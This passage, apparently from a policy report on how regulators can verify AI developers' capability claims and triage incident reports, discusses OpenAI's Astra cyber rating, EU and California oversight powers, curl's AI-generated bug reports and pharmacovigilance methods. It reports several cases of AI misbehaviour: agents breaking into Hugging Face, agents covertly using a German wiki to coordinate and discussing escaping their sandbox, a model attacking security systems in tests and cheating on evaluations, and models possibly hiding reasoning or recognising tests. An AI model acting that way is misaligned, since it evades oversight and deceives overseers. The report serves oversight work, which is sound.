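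After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard assigned task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. These results can't show whether Astra is better behaved than Sol or recognised that it was being tested.

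The reviewer can ask for the reasoning Astra wrote during the tests and for the share of attempts in which it mentioned being tested. OpenAI should also disclose whether it trained the model on that written reasoning, because a model penalised for suspicious thoughts may learn not to write them down. Records of how the model behaves in ordinary work inside the company are useful for comparison. METR thinks outsiders can't settle this question with a conventional test before release, because they need deep access to the company's internal systems.

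A model may also have seen a test's answers during training. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of these flaws during training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. These two discoveries are particularly good evidence of its ability because nobody could have published the answers.

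### Astra between "cannot rule out" and "Critical"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

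Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the level and released it on 3 September. A reviewer who waited for a definite rating would have had two days before the release.

Reviewers should treat "cannot rule out" as urgent at triage, because it means that the laboratory's tests no longer show that the model can safely be treated as below the capability level in question. They can do this without claiming that the model has reached that level. In the memo, they can record the rating as unresolved and list what would settle it, such as expert tests against a well-protected browser.

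During the 25 days before the declaration, the reviewer would first have had to find out who could use Astra and when OpenAI planned to release it, and then check OpenAI's temporary precautions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, so other work continued. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. A reviewer should have known about that decision before it took effect.

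It would also have made sense to warn the agencies that protect hospitals, power grids and other essential services, since they need time to prepare. Such a warning does little harm if the model turns out to be less capable. A public alarm or a demand to stop all work on the model would do much more, so the reviewer would need stronger evidence for either. The file should also include a date for another review, perhaps a week later, or sooner if OpenAI widened access or produced a new version.

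The September evidence was much stronger. OpenAI worked with experts to have Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In the browser test, opening a single file let the attack run commands on the computer.

A reviewer could still question whether this met the definition. One browser and one operating system may not count as "many" systems, and OpenAI did not explain how much the experts had helped. Its September summary described Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", a looser condition than "without human intervention". These doubts matter little here because OpenAI chose the more cautious rating. If a laboratory offered similar evidence that its model was just below the level, the reviewer would have to settle both whether the model had compromised enough systems and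 how much people had helped it.

### How a reviewer can get more evidence

The simplest way to judge a laboratory's findings is to ask the laboratory about them. In the EU, the AI Office can legally require companies that provide general-purpose models to answer its questions. Each request must state its purpose, the information required and a deadline. According to Mondaq, a company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

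The Office first used this power in late August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received requests. According to Mondaq, the requests to these companies concerned copyright and training data. A separate set, sent to some of the most advanced developers, covered security, outside testing of models and monitoring after release.

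The companies answered, but the Office was still analysing the replies in early November, Virkkunen told ECO. Astra went from a first warning to release in 27 days, so this process may be too slow for a similar case unless the Office sets a short deadline and has someone ready to read the answer. Binding questions also work only if the reviewer knows what to ask for. A request for "test results" might produce a success rate, which a specialist could check if the reviewer also requested the log of every attempt, including abandoned ones.

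If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, gives evaluators broad powers on paper. The Commission may demand access to the source code, the model's weights and the computers that run it, and may inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. This can include every kind of access that the company's own staff have. The Commission may also tell the company to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators do, so the company can't learn which tests they used.

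In urgent cases, the Commission can order temporary measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. But it needs initial evidence that the company has broken the AI Act. A dangerous capability is not in itself a breach, and it is uncertain how far the Act applies before a model goes on the market. A reviewer therefore could not have counted on such an order to delay Astra.

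These powers are a big change from May 2026, when The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access to it. The UK's institute had already tested the model, though it had no comparable legal power.

The AI Office does not appear to have announced an evaluation of its own yet. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) warned before the Office's powers took effect that the unit responsible for the most advanced models was small and that few outside experts were qualified to help. It cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission has sought outside contractors for technical help with AI safety, including tests of agents.

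A shortage of staff can prevent even a compulsory evaluation from being finished before a model is released. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed American framework that would require a government centre to test each frontier model before release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

Evaluators placed inside laboratories avoid some of the delay because they already know the systems when a worrying result appears. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) also tested Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and describes the exercise as a way to learn how embedded evaluators should work.

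An embedded evaluator may not be free to tell a regulator what it finds. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI a legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A shared review team would need its own right to receive the full findings.

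The work can also be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. A public authority repeating such work would need a budget for computing as well as salaries.

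### Verifying developers' claims in California

California has less power to inspect a laboratory. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

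The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, takes a more hopeful view in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report led by Scott Singer. The report presents SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. If the state regulates too early, it may be stuck with rules that don't work, but if it waits for better evidence, people may be harmed in the meantime. Under the law, the state therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims.

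The second half of that arrangement is still weak. The Carnegie paper itself calls for California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also lists the method for triaging incident information among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. The verification organisations planned under SB 813 can't help yet.

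Until they can, the Office of Emergency Services will mostly have a developer's summary and its published report. The office can record any refusal to supply the missing test conditions. It could also ask an outside specialist to review the laboratory's reasoning without running the model. METR (2025) did something similar when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models might commit sabotage. Such a review can expose a conclusion that doesn't follow from the tests, although it can't show that the testers tried hard enough.

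### What specialists and generalists can decide

Some people in the field think that only specialists with access to the model can judge a laboratory's findings. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception and similar risks, warns that governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control without deeper access. The case of GPT-5.6 Sol supports this, because someone who saw only the time horizon, and not the individual attempts, could not have known that cheating made it unreliable.

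The case for letting a generalist with a good memo screen these findings is that most of what a first reviewer needs is factual, such as the version, the token budget and the number of attempts. A careful generalist could calculate the intervals for the two Mythos versions, or notice that OpenAI's description of Astra was looser than its own definition. But a generalist will often not know whether a laboratory's answer is good. For example, only someone who has run capability tests would know whether a budget of 10 million tokens is generous.

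Neither view fits every decision. METR could not get a reliable time horizon even with access, and specialists are too scarce to read every incomplete submission. No published test appears to measure how well generalists screen capability findings, so the division in the table is a judgement based on the three cases.

| Decision | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Whether the finding is in scope and which version it concerns | Generalist |
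| Whether the laboratory must send more information | Generalist, with a checklist that specialists wrote |
| Whether the finding is urgent | Generalist, who can mark it urgent but needs a specialist to remove the mark |
| Whether the test supports the claim | Specialist who can read the logs |
| Whether the model could do more than the test showed | Specialist who can run the model |
| Whether to close the case because the model failed the test | Specialist who can run the model |

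The last row is strict because whether a model fails a test depends heavily on elicitation. If the model had failed in all twenty attempts to get into the simulated water utility, its true success rate could still be as high as 17 percent under the same conditions, and higher with a larger budget or better tools, so a generalist would not have enough evidence to close the file. With six successes, the generalist can safely send the case on without knowing anything about water utilities.

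The number of specialists needed may be manageable. The five to ten companies in O'Brien and colleagues' plan, reporting once a quarter, would send 20 to 40 submissions a year. If two specialists spent a month on each, the team would need between three and seven specialists. But OpenAI released Astra slightly less than a month after its first warning about the model, so the specialists would have to start work before all the documents arrived.

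## False, strategic and mass-produced reports

A reviewer can press a laboratory for its logs, but most reports come from people and companies the reviewer knows nothing about. Some of these reports are wrong or incomplete, and how the reviewer should respond depends on the reason.

### Four problems that need different responses

Some reporters make honest mistakes. The OECD's automated monitor created at least three entries about the agents that overran DseWiki, the German wiki, in 2026. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the takeover to spring 2024, another entry dates its start to May 2023, and a third combines it with the attack on Hugging Face. Reviewers should correct such mistakes and keep the rest of the report, because punishing the sender would mostly discourage people from reporting.

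Other reporters want to harm a rival or win a reward. A company might complain to the AI Office about a competitor's model a week before the model launches, hoping that news of an investigation will scare off customers. The complaint could still be true, since a rival has a motive to look for real faults and may know where to find them. The reviewer should therefore test the evidence as usual, ask whether the sender has a commercial interest, and keep the complaint confidential until the evidence is confirmed.

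A company can also mislead a reviewer without stating anything false. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but it set the terms. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the review covered roughly the week of the breach and gave the investigators only a few days in OpenAI's offices. The review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Every sentence in such a review can be accurate, so a reviewer who reads it has to ask what happened outside its scope as well as check what it says.

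The fourth problem is volume. With a language model, one person can send hundreds of polished reports, each of which may take a reviewer hours to check. The reports can be true or false, and curl, a small software project, has now received large numbers of both.

### What machine-written reports did to curl

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that there are about 30 billion copies in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. A security team of seven people assesses reports of flaws in it, and from April 2019 the project paid rewards for real ones.

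For the first five and a half years this worked well. Of 477 reports, 15 percent described real vulnerabilities and another 19 percent described ordinary bugs. Most of the rest were so obviously bad that the team could dismiss them within minutes.

In 2025 the bad reports became harder to recognise. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one from that May about a supposed attack through HTTP/3, a web protocol. It included instructions for setting up a test and output from a debugging tool, but the output was fake and the function named in the report did not exist in curl. Stenberg admitted that he had wasted far too much time on it.

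By July 2025, Stenberg judged about 20 percent of the year's reports to be "AI slop", and only about 5 percent of all reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. At that rate the team spent 30 to 240 hours for every real vulnerability, three times as much as when 15 percent of reports were real. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

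Stenberg ended the rewards on 31 January 2026, after the project had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. He explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, on his blog daniel.haxx.se, that he wanted to remove the incentive to submit "made up lies". He suspected that money was a large part of the problem, but it can't be the whole explanation, because by his own account other projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no meaningful increase in reports.

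| Period | Reports received | Share that were real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 in total | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Late May 2026 | More than one a day | Not published |
| 5 November 2026 | 45 in one email | 11% |

It is hard to tell whether ending the rewards helped. In early February, Stenberg thought it might not make much difference. According to a summary of Stenberg (2026), *High-Quality Chaos*, the quality of the reports suddenly improved in March, and by April the share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities had returned to its pre-2025 level. When someone on social media asked Stenberg what he had changed, he replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

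The team was busier than ever, even though false reports had nearly disappeared. In his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024, and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. The project then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report minor flaws publicly, so that anyone can help assess them, and has kept only serious ones private. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws.

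The latest large batch came from Anthropic, whose scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the team agreed that five were vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Few counted as vulnerabilities partly because curl had recently adopted a stricter definition. The scanner found something worth fixing in 41 of the 45 cases but greatly overrated its importance.

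Reviewers can't save time by discarding all machine-written reports. By late 2026, every vulnerability report curl received involved AI to some extent. In September, an Anthropic employee using the same scanner reported one of curl's worst flaws in years, and the curl team confirmed it within hours.

The improvement at curl may not carry over to reports about AI. A tool that looks for software flaws can check its findings by running the code, but a complaint about what a chatbot told someone can't be checked this way, so better tools might just produce more convincing false reports.

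### Sorting by rule at the National Vulnerability Database

The US National Vulnerability Database has too many reports, most of them about real flaws. Staff at NIST, which runs the database, add a severity score and a list of affected products to each numbered flaw's entry. Security teams use these details to decide what to repair first.

NIST (2026) reports that submissions to its vulnerability database in 2025 were about 3.6 times those in 2020, and that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Staff analysed nearly 42,000 vulnerabilities in 2025, 45 percent more than in any previous year, but still couldn't clear a backlog that had started to form in early 2024. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for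 Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every software flaw in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). According to VPN Central's *NIST shifts NVD to a risk-based model as CVE volume keeps climbing*, it now prioritises flaws that attackers are already exploiting, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software. NIST still lists every other flaw, but labels it as lowest priority and sets no date for analysis. It also moved the whole backlog from before 1 March to "Not Scheduled". Anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a particular flaw.

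Staff in an overloaded office can apply this rule in seconds, because they only need to know which product has the flaw and whether anyone is exploiting it. Users can also see which entries nobody at NIST has examined, whereas an ordinary backlog leads them to expect an answer.

A rule that puts exploited flaws first could fail for a flaw in, say, a program that only private clinics use, because the flaw might wait indefinitely until somebody exploited it. An AI authority that put known harm first would have the same trouble with capability findings, since a new capability has by definition hurt nobody yet. It would need a separate rule for those findings.

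NIST also no longer routinely calculates its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the flaw has supplied one. This avoids duplicate work, but the submitter is often the software's maker, which may prefer a low score. An AI authority that accepted developers' own severity ratings to save time would take the same risk.

### Learning from reports that nobody has verified

Drug and vaccine regulators have used unverified reports for decades. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) accepts reports from anyone and doesn't require proof that the vaccine caused the illness. A doctor once tested it by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The system accepted the report, and staff later contacted him to ask if they could delete it.

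Analysts don't begin by checking whether each report is true. They look for a product that people report together with one particular reaction unusually often, and then investigate those cases. Suppose that 20 of the 500 reports about drug A concern liver injury, and that 1,000 of the 100,000 reports about all other drugs do. The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

(20 / 500) / (1,000 / 100,000) = 4% / 1% = 4

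Liver injury is four times as common among reports about drug A as among reports about other drugs. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio of at least 2 is worth a closer look if there are at least three cases and a statistical test indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Publicity can distort this ratio in either direction. In the table, the figures for other drugs stay the same, and so does the number of patients drug A has harmed.

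| Situation | Liver reports about drug A | All reports about drug A | Liver share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any publicity | 20 | 500 | 4% | 4 |
| A television programme on liver injury prompts 80 more reports | 100 | 580 | 17% | 17 |
| A programme on rashes prompts 1,500 rash reports instead | 20 | 2,000 | 1% | 1 |

The programme on rashes is the more dangerous of the two because it hides an existing warning. An analyst can guard against both effects by repeating the calculation with only the reports that arrived before the broadcast, which brings the ratio back to 4.

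Even an undistorted ratio of 4 doesn't prove that drug A damages livers. Investigators next read the individual cases to see whether the injury started after the first dose, whether it eased when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether another medicine could explain it. If they still suspect the drug, researchers test the suspicion with medical records. In 1999, VAERS had 15 reports of infants whose bowels had become blocked after they received a new vaccine against rotavirus. US officials suspended the vaccine's use in July, researchers compared sick infants with healthy ones, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

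An AI authority could calculate the same ratio for, say, reports of leaked personal data, comparing one chatbot with all the others. It wouldn't need to know how many people use each chatbot, a figure Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate for their trends. If the ratio was high, staff could pick out individual cases and ask the developer whether the leaks stop when it switches off a feature, much as a doctor asks what happens when a patient stops taking a drug.

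False reports can distort the ratio, a weakness that matters more for AI than for medicines. A rival that sent 80 false complaints about leaks would raise the ratio exactly as the programme on liver injury did. A high ratio therefore justifies an investigation but never a punishment. Like trend monitoring, the ratio also doesn't help with one-off events such as the DseWiki takeover, where the reviewer has to judge each source separately.

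### Who could know what about DseWiki

ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that DseWiki is about 25 years old and had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. A reviewer can therefore attribute almost any recent edit to the takeover or the clean-up.

Four researchers found the activity in late August 2026 while searching the internet for unauthorised AI agents. Willison (2026) summarises their timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. On 11 May, agents made test edits on the UseModWiki Sandbox page, and on 24 May they started posting on DseWiki. A human moderator deleted their posts on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, then stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. Some news reports give 11 May as the start date, apparently counting from the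 test edits.

The published totals also differ. ABC Color gives the researchers' count as 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The higher figures may include other pages or sites. The researchers could count only names, and an agent can use several names or share one with other agents, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents took part.

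Different people could know different parts of the story.

| Source | What they could know first-hand | What they could not know |
|---|---|---|
| The four researchers | The edits, their times and some public server logs | Which model made them, and what OpenAI had told it to do |
| The site's owner and moderator | What the agents damaged, what people deleted and who visited | Who was behind it |
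| OpenAI | The agents' instructions and traffic, and when its staff found out | The full effect on the site |
| Employees who spoke to Reuters | What colleagues and managers said internally | Possibly the full technical record |
| European Commission | What OpenAI reported and on what date | Whether OpenAI left anything out |

A reviewer can check the researchers' account without trusting them, because they published their data. Willison turned it into a database that anyone can search. It is harder to check whether the agents belonged to OpenAI. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that only about half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and anyone can choose such a name. About 98.5 percent of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which many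 companies besides OpenAI use.

OpenAI's own conduct is better evidence. It later publicly described the "wiki incident" as misalignment, meaning that its AI had failed to follow human intentions, and sent the Commission an incident report. A company has little reason to accept blame for someone else's agents. A reviewer could confirm the link by asking OpenAI for its records of outgoing traffic and matching them against the times of, say, 200 randomly chosen edits. This would also show whether the accounts with neutral names belonged to OpenAI.

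The date when OpenAI found out is still in dispute. In Nolan's account of the research, the agents stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI viewed the site, which would mean that someone at OpenAI knew by June. Seetharaman and Satter describe visits by OpenAI employees after the episode, and their sources said that officials had learned of it "weeks ago", which could mean August. The wiki's server logs should contain the dates of these visits, so a reviewer could at least settle when they happened without relying on anyone's memory.

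Other claims depend entirely on insiders. Four people told Reuters that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen OpenAI's internal investigation. OpenAI replied that its legal team had not discouraged investigation of the incident. That denial covers only the lawyers, so both statements could be partly true. A reviewer would need internal messages or an interview with one of the four to find out more.

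The Commission can best judge how forthcoming OpenAI was, because it knows when the report arrived. OpenAI volunteered the information if it filed the report before the researchers went public on 4 September, but was reacting to the news if it filed over the following weekend. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report, but not when. Hennis (2026) adds in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Commission has not named the legal provision under which OpenAI filed it.

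A memo on the case could therefore express high confidence that OpenAI's agents took over the wiki, medium confidence in the number of edits and low confidence in the number of agents. It should leave open when the company knew.

### What each defence costs

An authority can make it harder to send bad reports, but most ways of doing so also stop some good ones. The table shows the likely effects of these measures on two groups whose reports an authority needs. No study appears to have measured these effects for AI reports.

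| Defence | Most useful against | Newcomers | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | One person posing as many | Minor nuisance | Shut out if they fear exposure |
| Reproducible evidence | Invented reports | Shut out if they lack technical skill | Shut out if they can't copy files safely |
| Reputation scores | Repeat offenders who want to keep their accounts | Start at the back of the queue | Can't build a reputation anonymously |
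| Fees or deposits | Bulk reports sent for money | Shut out if they can't pay | Leave a payment record |
| Penalties for false statements | Companies that lie | Discouraged if unsure of the facts | Exposed to threats from employers |
| Protected channels | Companies that leave things out | Little help without an inside connection | Main route |

Identity checks stop a single sender from inventing a hundred complainants, though a named person can still lie. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the EU's only anonymous route is its whistleblower tool, which is for people with a professional connection to the provider. A nurse afraid to criticise her hospital's new AI system doesn't work for its developer, so she would have to give the AI Office her name and trust it to keep the complaint confidential.

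Evidence that a reviewer can reproduce is the best protection against false reports, where available. The curl project asks reporters for a small program that triggers the flaw, and running it proves much more than reading pasted output. AI incidents are harder to reproduce because a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day, and the developer may have replaced the model. Asking members of the public to repeat a test that had produced instructions for a weapon would also be reckless. A reviewer can instead ask for the account name and the time of the conversation, which should let the company find it in its logs.

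Reputation scores are informative. In its first five and a half years, curl paid rewards for 69 vulnerabilities to 27 people, and five of those people found 44 of them. The other 22 found the remaining 25, one or two each. But if curl had sent everyone with fewer than two earlier successes to the back of the queue, reports of 35 of the 69 vulnerabilities would have started there. A low score also does little to deter dishonest reporters. Stenberg found that people he banned could open new accounts.

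A deposit deters people who report for money. curl paid about $500 for a minor flaw, so someone whose reports succeeded 5 percent of the time could expect to earn $25 per report. If they had to put down $30 and lost it whenever a report failed, they would lose $28.50 per report on average, and reporting would be unprofitable. A researcher who was right 15 percent of the time would still make about $50 per report. Stenberg nevertheless rejected charging reporters, because handling refunds and foreign payments takes work and some people with real findings would stay away.

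Making people risk $30 to file a report looks much harder to justify for an AI authority, which pays no rewards. A patient who received dangerous advice from a chatbot would have nothing to gain by risking the money, and a company that wanted to damage a rival would hardly notice the cost. The fee that Takáts proposed for banks is easier to defend because banks have to file reports anyway.

Penalties for false statements suit companies better than individuals. A developer has the lawyers and records to check a statement before making it, but a customer who could be fined for getting the facts wrong might not report at all. Even for companies, these penalties don't cover selective reporting unless the authority asks a direct question. For example, it could require a developer to list every similar event since January, including those the developer had decided not to report, and then punish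 an incomplete list as a false answer.

Such a question only works if someone, often an employee, can reveal that the list is incomplete. A protected channel is therefore the main defence against selective reports, but it's also the easiest channel to abuse, since an authority can't fine or ban a sender it can't identify. Staff should treat an anonymous message as a lead and look for confirmation elsewhere. They could ask the source for the date of a meeting or the title of an internal document, then request a wide range of records from the company so that the request doesn't identify the source.

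If software reads the reports first, some senders will choose wording they expect to raise or lower a report's rating, or hide text in the report that a person wouldn't notice. This is another reason not to let software close a case, and it shouldn't be able to contact a company either.

An authority could control volume by limiting how many unread reports each sender may have in the queue. With a limit of five, a newcomer's first report would wait no longer than anyone else's, and a company that had found 45 problems would have to choose the five that mattered most. Stenberg did something similar when he filed Anthropic's 45 findings over several days to avoid overloading his colleagues. Senders could evade the limit by using false names, so it would work best in channels that check identity. The authority would also need an exception for emergencies, since a sender's sixth report could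 be urgent.
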